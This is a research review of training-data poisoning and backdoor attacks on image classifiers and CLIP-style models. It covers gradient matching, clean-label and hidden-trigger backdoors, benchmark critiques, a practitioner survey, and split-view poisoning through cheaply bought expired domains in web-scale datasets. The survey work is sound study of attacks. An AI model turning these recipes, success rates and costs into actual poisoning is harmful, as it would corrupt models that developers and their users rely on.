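Geiping and colleagues proved that if the alignment lasts and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. But they could arrange the alignment for only one set of weights, those of an already trained surrogate. Only experiments can show whether it lasts through a whole training run from a random start. In a run they tracked, the alignment stayed positive throughout on poisoned data but not on clean data.

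They tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with ten targets and eight newly trained networks for each. At a poison rate of 1%, and with no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time. Feature collision under the same conditions succeeded 1.25% of the time. (Geiping and colleagues call their attacker "gray-box", but this attacker knows the victim's architecture.)

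Developers commonly shift, crop and mirror their training pictures at random, and this alone cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91% when the researchers applied similar random changes while making the poison. Because the practice is so common, an attacker can assume the victim uses it without knowing anything about the victim's training.

*Witches' Brew* was also the first demonstration of such an attack on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection of over a million photographs. Poisoning 0.05% of the images, with pixel changes of at most 8, succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so 0.05% of the collection is about half of the one class that the poison images belong to. An attacker who uploads photographs of Labradors would have to supply about half of the Labrador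 photographs that the victim collects.

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. The attacker matches the average gradient of several images that carry the trigger, instead of the gradient of one target image. These attacks need many samples too. According to Souri and colleagues, an earlier backdoor of this kind succeeded just over 10% of the time with 25 poison images. Researchers have since extended clean-label backdoors to models that process both images and text. *CBV* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a correctly labelled but poisoned dataset without knowing the architecture, weights or training procedure of the models others will train on it.

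### Poison made on one network and used on another

Networks of different design that learn from similar pictures end up with partly similar features. As a result, a small change to an image that shifts it towards the target in one network often has some effect in another. How much depends on the pair of networks. Geiping and colleagues measured it on a benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues had designed for comparing attacks, with 100 trials for each combination, a poison rate of 1% and pixel changes of at most 8:

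| Surrogates used to make the poison | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison made on ResNet-18 carried over fairly well to MobileNet-V2, which resembles it, and poorly to VGG11. Adding more copies of the same surrogate made no difference on VGG11, but using a mixture of architectures did. That mixture included VGG11 itself, so the last row shows that one set of poison images can work on several architectures the attacker has included, but not whether it would work on one the attacker has left out.

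Poison can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, poison made on a ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two quite different networks, one of them a VGG13, but poison made on the VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet20. The researchers suggest this is because the VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and may have kept the ResNet20's poison from becoming too specific to one network. If they are right, an attacker who has to guess the victim's network would do better with the surrogate that produces the strongest poison than with the one that seems most likely to match.

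The closest thing to a gray-box test in this work used Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model on a customer's dataset without disclosing the architecture or training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images that they had made using a ResNet20, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. At a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. With only 20 models, one more or one fewer success would change the rate by five percentage points.

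Geiping and colleagues uploaded a copy of ImageNet poisoned for a single target and trained a model on it five times. The poison rate was 0.1%, about as many images as one class contains, and pixel values could change by up to 32. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one run and among its top five in every run. Both tests show that poison can work on a system whose design the attacker has never seen, but they are too small to show how often it does, and they concern the service as it was in 2020.

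### Which gap in the attacker's knowledge matters most

Not knowing the architecture is only one of an outsider's handicaps. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a framework that treats four of them separately. The name is an acronym:

- **Features:** which of the properties that the model uses are known to the attacker?
- **Algorithms:** how much does the attacker know about the learning method and its settings?
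- **Instances:** how many of the victim's training examples does the attacker have?
- **Leverage:** which of the features can the attacker change?

To measure each handicap, the researchers designed a clean-label attack called StingRay and tested it on a detector of malicious Android apps. The detector is a linear classifier that checks each app for 545,333 features, such as the permissions it requests. To get one particular malicious app past the detector, the attacker uses StingRay to add some of that app's features to harmless apps, then leaves the altered apps for the victim to collect.

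Antivirus programs assign the labels here, so the attack fails if they rate the altered apps as malicious. To see how often this happens, Suciu and colleagues built thousands of altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% also counted as harmless.

They then ran 1,717 attacks under each of several restrictions:

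| What the attacker lacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Knowledge of 80% of the features | 3% |
| Knowledge of 40% of the features | 12% |
| The victim's learning algorithm | 33% |
| The settings of that algorithm | 35% |
| 90% of the victim's training examples | 27% |
| All of the victim's examples, with 8,514 similar ones instead | 21% |
| The power to change about 60% of the features | 32% |

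Hiding features from the attacker hurt the attack most, and also misled the attacker about how well it worked. With 80% of the features hidden, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on the attacker's own surrogate but only 3% of the time on the real detector. Limited leverage became a serious obstacle when the attacker also had few training examples, with success falling to 16% when the attacker had a tenth of them. Not knowing the algorithm, the defining limit of a gray-box attacker, hurt the attack comparatively little.

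On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, no restriction made much difference. The attack succeeded on 70% of 100 targets with full knowledge and on 62% to 78% under the restrictions. One likely reason is that a photograph's features are its pixels, which anyone can see, so the classifier's owner can keep little about them secret. The figures also depend on conditions that favor the attacker. Networks train on small batches of samples, and Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that poison filled at least an eighth of every batch in these experiments. Someone who only posts pictures can't control the batches, so the malware results are the better guide to the effect of each restriction.

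### Pictures that nobody labels

Some developers label only a small part of their data and use semi-supervised learning, in which the model trains on the labelled examples, assigns provisional labels to the much larger unlabelled set, and trains on those as well. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit the provisional labelling.

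The attacker uploads the target image t itself. In addition, the attacker picks a labelled image x of the desired class from the victim's dataset and uploads a chain of blends between the two,

(1 − α)x + αt,

with α rising from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the blend is x, which the model soon classifies correctly. The next blend is almost identical, so it gets the same label, and once the model trains on that label the one after it follows. The label spreads along the chain until it reaches the target.

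Many of the blends would look odd to a person, but checking every picture by hand would cancel the savings from using unlabelled data. Carlini found that it was enough for poison to make up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, whereas clean-label attacks on labelled data with the same goal needed 1%. More accurate learning methods were also easier to poison. The attack needs no surrogate model, because blending pixels doesn't involve a network, but the attacker has to know at least one labelled picture that the victim uses.

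### Data, computing power and a chosen target

For attacks on labelled data that rely on surrogates, the attacker needs pictures similar to the victim's, but not the same ones. Zhu and colleagues found that poison still transferred when surrogates and victims had no training images in common. Both sets of images came from CIFAR-10, however, and a real attacker would have to guess what kind of pictures the victim collects. Gradient matching requires only the images to be poisoned and one trained network, which can be public.

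Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. *MetaPoison* took about six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poison images for CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would need over 500 days of processor time for ImageNet, where gradient matching took less than four hours. The number of images is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to get each one into the dataset. Souri and colleagues note that gradient matching needs several hundred of them to make a network reliably misclassify one small picture. They aim to reduce that number by using an image generator to make suitable starting pictures, instead of altering randomly chosen photographs.

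The attacker has to choose the target image before making the poison, and the chance of success can vary widely with that choice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, trying to give each one every possible wrong label. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time for 59% of the image-label pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

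They traced much of the difference to how consistently clean networks recognise the target. For each picture, they measured how often 100 networks classified it correctly throughout training. Attacks on one picture of a car, which the networks got right 99.9% of the time, succeeded in only 22% of attempts. Attacks on another picture succeeded in 99% of attempts, but the clean networks had recognised it less than 3% of the time, so little of that success was due to the poison. In 72,000 further runs covering all ten classes, the gap was widest for some classes, such as aeroplanes, where attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the pictures that clean networks recognised most consistently and 94% of the time on those they recognised least consistently.

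The gap between easy and hard targets also widens when there is less poison. With pictures of dogs as targets, attacks with a 1% poison rate worked nearly every time on both easy and hard pictures. At 0.1%, or 50 images, they worked in 66% of attempts on the easy pictures and 26% on the hard ones. The networks in these tests were small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to today's vision models. Xu and colleagues also gave their attacker the victim's architecture, training method and clean data in order to measure the strongest possible threat. They note that attacks through surrogate models perform much worse.

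## Two checks on the assumptions of laboratory attacks

The researchers who designed the attacks described so far also chose the network, training settings and amount of poison used to test them. Two groups have examined whether those choices were realistic. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the conditions of well-known attacks on image classifiers and measured how often each attack still worked. Grosse and colleagues asked people who build AI systems how much of their training data an outsider could reach.

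### Two backdoors with correct labels

The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues began with four attacks. Two are the targeted attacks feature collision and convex polytope, which place poison near or around the target in feature space. The other two are backdoor attacks for an attacker who can't change labels.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class. This failed on CIFAR-10 because a network can recognise a bird without relying on the trigger. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.

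They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them. Take a picture x with its correct label y, and a separate network that the attacker has already trained, with weights θ. The attacker searches for the altered picture x′ that maximises

L(F(θ, x′), y),

while keeping x′ within a small fixed distance of x. Training lowers this loss by changing the weights, whereas the attacker raises it by changing the pixels. A person still sees a bird in x′, but its features are now a poor guide to the label "bird", and the trigger is a good one. Because random cropping and mirroring can remove or move a pattern in one corner, Turner and colleagues also tried a version with the pattern in all four. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this attack the clean-label backdoor.

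Its trigger is still present in the training pictures. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of them altogether. Suppose the attacker wants triggered dogs to be classified as birds. Let s be a picture of a dog with the trigger pasted on. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a bird and searches for the poison image p that minimises

‖φ(p) − φ(s)‖²,

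with no pixel more than 16 away from its original value. This is feature collision with a triggered dog as the target. A single such image would help only with that dog and that position of the trigger. So Saha and colleagues made many poison images together, and at every step they drew new dogs, pasted the trigger in random places and paired each dog with a poison image whose features were close to its own.

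In their main test, the victim retrained the last layer of a public network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They added 100 poison images to the 800 images of the target class. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 98% to 40%, although the trigger covered less than 2% of the image. However, the attacker had the victim's frozen layers and so could compute φ exactly.

### Changing one condition at a time

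Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated an original test of each attack. For every trial they randomly picked one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, the attacker's class and the pictures to alter. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope had mostly used a single pair of classes and the same trained networks throughout. Each new figure is an average over 100 trials, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points. A backdoor trial counted as a success if the network assigned the triggered target image to the attacker's class.

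They then changed one condition, measured again, and restored it before changing the next:

| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary optimisation and data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
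| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Poison made on a different network from the victim's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

"Ordinary optimisation" means stochastic gradient descent, the usual rule for adjusting the weights of image classifiers. Feature collision and convex polytope had only faced networks trained with another rule, called Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained in the usual way are much harder to poison, but their own appendix supports this for only one of the two attacks. Once the victim used data augmentation, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with the usual rule, so the change of rule did not hurt it. Convex polytope fell from 37% to 12%. (The appendix gives 12% where the main text gives 19%.)

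The choice of network mattered even more for feature collision. The original tests of that attack and of the hidden-trigger backdoor used variants of AlexNet, which a developer in 2021 was unlikely to pick. Convex polytope shows no change in that row because its original test already used a ResNet-18. Similarly, the clean-label backdoor stayed at 86% when poison and victim came from different networks, because they had already differed in its original test.

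The limit on pixel changes affects what counts as "clean-label". The original feature collision attack penalised large changes but set no firm limit, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. For the clean-label backdoor, Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the limit to the finished poison image, including the patch. At a limit of 8, the patch is almost transparent in the training pictures, which helps to explain the fall from 86% to 10%.

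An attacker who wants a classifier to miss one particular car must deal with lighting and camera angles that the poison images were not designed for. To simulate a second photograph of the same object, the experiment flipped the target image left to right, and feature collision then failed in 93% of trials.

Some changes helped the attacker. Convex polytope did better when the victim had pretrained on a separate dataset, as is normal in transfer learning. Enlarging the clean-label backdoor's patch from three by three pixels to five by five raised its success rate to 97%. Feature collision had not been tested on unusually easy classes, since it succeeded 80% of the time on its original pairing, aeroplanes disguised with frogs, and 92% of the time on random pairs. The original figures were therefore sensitive to the experimental setup, but not all of them were too high. The row with different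 networks is the most relevant to a gray-box attacker, and in it three of the four attacks succeeded at most 16% of the time.

### The attacks under common rules

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues then gave them all the same task. No pixel could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale, and backdoors could use any 5×5-pixel patch. In the transfer-learning test, the victim retrained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. In the other test, the victim trained from scratch on all 50,000. The attacker poisoned 1% of the images in each test, or 25 and 500 images respectively. The attacker had a ResNet-18, and the networks unknown to the attacker were a VGG11 and a MobileNet-V2.

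They added two newer attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope. Bullseye polytope is a variant of convex polytope that aims to put the target in the middle of the polytope instead of anywhere inside it.

| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | From scratch, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
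| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Bullseye polytope was by far the strongest attack on a known network but lost almost all of that advantage on an unknown one. Gradient matching was the only attack that succeeded more than rarely against networks trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, however, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%. That test had only 25 trials, and the attacker knew the architecture and could poison 250 pictures, half the size of one class.

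The success rates for unknown networks are low partly because the attacker used a single surrogate. In another transfer-learning test, with 250 poison images (a poisoning rate of 10%), making the poison on several architectures raised feature collision's success against unknown networks from 17% to 69%, and convex polytope's from 5% to 37%. An attacker with more surrogates and more poison can therefore do much better than the success rates in the table, if they can place that much poison.

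The benchmark's rules may also be too strict in requiring poison that a person would not notice, since a developer with millions of scraped pictures looks at few of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that getting past automated checks may matter more in practice than looking natural. An attacker who accepts a visible patch on a correctly labelled picture has an easier task than the one in the benchmark.

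### The same percentage in datasets of different sizes

One result concerns how researchers report attacks in general. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, so that the poison count rose from 5 to 500. Each attack otherwise kept its original set-up:

| Poison count and dataset size | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
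|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope appears far superior to the clean-label backdoor when the training set has 500 images, and far inferior when it has 50,000. The attacks' mechanisms may explain this. A network needs enough examples of a trigger to learn it, so five stamped images achieve little. Convex polytope relies on the last layer fitting every poison image closely, which is harder when that layer must also fit 49,500 clean images. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not test these explanations. When they repeated the comparison under the common transfer-learning rules, success stayed low for most attacks and showed no clear trend with training-set size.

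They also estimated how many pictures one person could plausibly supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 pictures (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), so whoever ran it would control 5% to 14% of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, 10% of one class is 0.01% of the whole. The gradient-matching attacks on ImageNet poisoned 0.05% to 0.1% of the images, five to ten times that share. But a search in 2021 is only a rough guide, and an attacker might control more than one source.

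### Later attacks and the sensitivity that remained

Newer methods soon outperformed the two backdoors in the benchmark. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, hid the trigger with gradient matching instead of feature collision. They poisoned the pictures with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while making the poison. In their comparison on networks trained from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded on 4.1% of triggered images, the clean-label backdoor on 3.7% and the new attack on 80.5%.

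This comparison allowed pixel changes of up to 16, twice the benchmark's limit. At a limit of 8, the new attack's success on a ResNet-18 fell from 85% to 37%. Success also depended on the number of poison images, rising from 25% with 50 images to 50% with 100 and 85% with 500.

Souri and colleagues also tested the attack when the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture. Poison made on one ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on other architectures. When they used several surrogates but left out the victim's architecture, success was 63% on ResNet-18, 55% on VGG11 and 42% on MobileNet-V2. These are strong results for a gray-box attacker, but this attacker could read the whole training set, train surrogates on it and choose the best pictures to alter. Someone who uploads photographs for an unknown crawler can't do that. Souri and colleagues also report large differences between runs,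 with the attack working on almost every triggered image in some and very few in others. They warn practitioners against assuming that results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet will carry over to their own data.

The clean-label backdoor in *Narcissus* (2022) requires the attacker to have only typical examples of the target class, and it poisons 0.05% of the training data or less. Its reported success rate was 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label backdoors whose attackers knew the entire training set. But its success still depends heavily on which pictures the attacker poisons. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), the same attack succeeded 56% of the time with randomly chosen pictures, 90% with pictures that were hard to learn and 13% with easy ones. This fits Turner and colleagues' explanation.

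The benchmark also chooses its targets at random, so its average success rates hide how much an attack's success depends on the target. Xu and colleagues reused the benchmark's transfer-learning set-up and sorted the targets by how consistently clean networks recognised them. Feature collision succeeded on 1% of the most consistently recognised images and 28% of the least, while bullseye polytope succeeded on 50% and 95%. Xu and colleagues also point out that these experiments replace clean pictures with poisoned ones, whereas a real outsider can only add pictures. Replacement is easier for the attacker because it removes some of the clean pictures that would counteract the poison.

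Larger benchmarks have followed. *BackdoorBench* also criticises inconsistent settings, and covers 12 attacks, 16 defences and five poison rates in 11,492 paired evaluations. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compares attacks under practical and idealised conditions for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only their changes to the model.

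### What 271 practitioners reported

All these tests begin with poison already in the dataset. Whether an outsider could put it there depends on how organisations collect data, and until recently the evidence was mostly about how much organisations feared poisoning, not how exposed they were to it. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, cite a survey of 28 organisations that worried more about data poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning.

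Grosse and colleagues surveyed AI practitioners about exposure. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people through personal contacts, social media and online communities of practitioners. Participants had to be working with AI at the time, and only using a tool like ChatGPT did not count. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Each participant described one project, and 201 answered every question.

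Direct access to training data was rare. Third parties could not access the training data of 71.6% of participants, and 6.6% said that third parties could. Only 4.7% also let third parties submit inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attacker needs to do.

An outsider who cannot change the finished dataset may still be able to alter its sources, so Grosse and colleagues also asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, which rules out this kind of attack. Another 10% of that group took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

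For the comparison with research, they used the survey of poisoning papers by Cinà and colleagues, and added one more paper, Carlini's attack on unlabelled data:

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Practitioners with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
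| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

About a fifth of participants skipped the question. The last two figures in the right-hand column are upper estimates, because the answer options did not match the ranges in the papers. Even so, the range that researchers studied most was the least common in practice. Projects tended to use either a lot of public data or little to none.

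### How far the survey narrows the threat

The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 5% of the data also works where more than 5% is open. Grosse and colleagues calculate that such an attack could apply to 40.6% of the projects in their sample, not just the 20.4% in the "under 10%" row. Likewise, an attack that needs 20% is possible in principle against a project that takes most of its data from the web.

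But that reasoning assumes that the attacker controls all the public data. A project may take 60% of its pictures from the internet without any one person supplying more than a tiny part of them. The share of public data is therefore an upper limit on the poison rate, and a single outsider's actual share is usually far below it. The survey has no information on how far below, or on how carefully the participants checked the data they collected.

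The other reply is that many attacks need much less than 10%. Carlini's attack poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled data, *Narcissus* 0.05% of the training set, and the face-recognition backdoors of Chen and colleagues needed a few dozen pictures among 600,000. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says that most backdoor research uses rates of 5% or lower, on the grounds that an outsider who wants to stay unnoticed can't use more. In the older count by Cinà and colleagues, most backdoor papers used rates of at least 10%. Practice may have changed since then, but not everywhere, as Khan and Abusaqer used rates of 5% to 20% in experiments published in 2026.

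Later surveys of practitioners have added little about access. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals about their experience and concerns. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no measurable difference. The sample is too small to establish how common such worry is, and the questions were more about opinions than data sources.

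The sample of Grosse and colleagues is much larger, but the answers are self-reported and date from 2023, and over three quarters of the participants' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. Grosse and colleagues compared the participants with a large survey of data scientists and found similar ages, education and company sizes, so the sample gives a fair picture of ordinary AI projects. These often work with small inputs: more than half of the participants reported between 10 and 1,000 features per example, and datasets like ImageNet were rare. Participants at companies with more mature AI projects also tended to use less public data. The developers of the largest image and language models, by contrast, scrape much of the public web, so the 47% of participants whose data was closed at both ends is little evidence about them.

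## Buying expired web addresses listed in image datasets

Developers who train models on pictures from the public web often start with a dataset that contains no pictures. It is a long list in which each row gives the web address of an image and a caption, and anyone who wants the images has to fetch them from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can take over some of the addresses by buying domain names whose owners have let them lapse. They call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it later see different pictures at the same address. (The same study covers timed edits to Wikipedia, which suit an attacker who can hold a page for only a few minutes.)

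### Lists of addresses instead of images

The images take up too much space to distribute. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022, lists over five billion of them, totalling several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy also discourage publishers from distributing other people's photographs, and LAION (2024) stresses that it has never distributed any image content itself. CommonPool, published in 2023, likewise lists the addresses of 12.8 billion images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how CommonPool's users run a script that visits every address and downloads the picture there.

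The i-th entry in the dataset pairs an address uᵢ with a caption cᵢ. The compilers found the image xᵢ at uᵢ. A developer who visits uᵢ months or years later receives an image x′ᵢ, and cannot tell from the address and caption alone whether it is the same picture. Often it isn't, because the holder of a domain name must keep paying a regular fee to keep it. If the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and decide what its server returns for every address under it. Criminals already buy lapsed domains to spread malware or to take over e-mail accounts attached to them.

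The new owner can't edit the list, so the captions stay as they were. But the attacker can read all the captions before buying any addresses, and can choose ones that will be wrong for the new image. This puts the attacker closer to the position of a dirty-label attacker than a clean-label one. For example, someone who wants a model to classify a certain photograph as an apple can buy addresses whose captions mention apples, and put the photograph there.

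The swapped picture also avoids the compilers' filters. CommonPool's compilers removed offensive and duplicate material before they released the list, so they checked only the original images. A developer may run further filters after downloading the images.

### How much of each list was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten lists in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They left out domains held by resellers, which can be slow and expensive to obtain. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

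*Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* reports these results for seven of the lists. The last two columns are lower bounds, and the download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from the slides of a talk by Carlini.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
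| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets generally had more lapsed domains, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains they collected first to lapse.

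At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for about $60 a year. The price is so low because one domain can host many of the listed images. These measurements don't show what the same money would buy today, but more of the listed domains have probably expired since then.

### Who was still downloading the images

Poison placed this way reaches only people who download the images after the purchase, so the size of the threat depends on how many people still download images from the old lists. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request to these domains for a year from August 2022. Their server responded that the requested image did not exist, so the study did not poison anyone's data.

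The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of which had nothing to do with the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a download only if a single IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in that dataset. Of the 2,401 IP addresses that requested images from Conceptual Captions, only 64 met both conditions. Most of those counted as downloading Conceptual 12M also requested its images in the order of the list. That order is random, so they were very probably working through the list to download the dataset.

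Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses downloads that were spread over several machines or covered only part of a list. Partial downloads are common with the billion-image lists because developers draw smaller selections from them.

The owner of a listed domain can be almost certain that their images will be included in every later download, provided that the developer doesn't check or filter what arrives, whereas someone who uploads photographs elsewhere has to wait for a crawler to collect them.

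### A search for earlier attacks

This attack had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried it out. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset was released and whose images had also changed.

The researchers had the original image files for Conceptual Captions. They compared images by appearance and found one domain that fitted the description among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a reseller whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more, but in both cases the original owner had merely let the registration lapse and had resaved the images in a different format.

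The researchers compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had changed at least slightly. The researchers looked more closely at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found none that seemed malicious.

The search found no attack, but it covered only two datasets and ended before the paper made the method public, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used the method since. An attacker could also have bought a few small domains that the closer inspection missed.

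### How a model learns from captions

The face datasets in the table have ordinary labels, but the newer datasets have captions. Developers use captioned datasets to train models such as CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding, and the other turns a caption c into an embedding g(c) of the same length. Training brings each image's embedding close to its own caption's embedding and keeps it away from those of other captions, which is why the method is called contrastive learning.

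Let sim(a, b) measure how similar two embeddings are. In a batch of n pairs, the j-th image adds the loss

−log [ exp(sim(f(xⱼ), g(cⱼ))/τ) / (exp(sim(f(xⱼ), g(c₁))/τ) + … + exp(sim(f(xⱼ), g(cₙ))/τ)) ],

where τ is a positive number that training also adjusts. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the image becomes much more similar to its own caption than to the other n − 1. A matching term compares each caption with all n images, and the total loss averages the two kinds.

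The finished model can classify pictures without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model assigns a picture to the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. To change the result, an attacker has to move the picture's embedding towards that of the wrong caption.

### Poisoning with captions of the attacker's choice

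*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to attack such models. Its attacker can add images and captions to the training data. For targeted poisoning, the attacker adds the target image several times, each with a different caption that mentions the wrong class. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model.

The captions have to differ because training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair in two ways. It can move the image's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or move the caption's embedding towards the image's. If a photograph of a dog appears with a dozen different captions about basketball, moving the photograph's embedding is easier than moving those of all the captions.

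The attack sometimes succeeded when only one training pair in a million was poisoned. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, the model assigned the target image to the attacker's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 40% of cases. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million from another collection, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini's earlier attack on unlabelled data needed a poisoning rate 1,000 times as high.

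Carlini and Terzis attribute this partly to overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples too closely. Contrastive models show a larger gap than ordinary classifiers between their performance on training data and on new data. The attacker also has an easier task than in gradient matching, because the model trains on the target itself, paired with a false description.

A backdoor required more poisoned images. The researchers put a small chequered patch in the top left corner of various images and gave them captions about the attacker's chosen class. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 images in Conceptual Captions, the backdoor worked half the time. The patch dominated the embeddings, so any two images that carried it had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse at zero-shot classification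 of clean images.

A model can learn a backdoor that nobody planted. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found an image that appears 798 times in Conceptual Captions (about 0.03% of the pairs) and acts as a trigger in a publicly available model trained on that dataset. They also found "no longer available" placeholder pictures paired with the captions of removed images, a form of accidental split-view poisoning. The embeddings of poisoned images have fewer close neighbours than those of clean images, so standard outlier detection methods could clean a dataset of millions of pairs within 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

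### A simulated attack on LAION-400M

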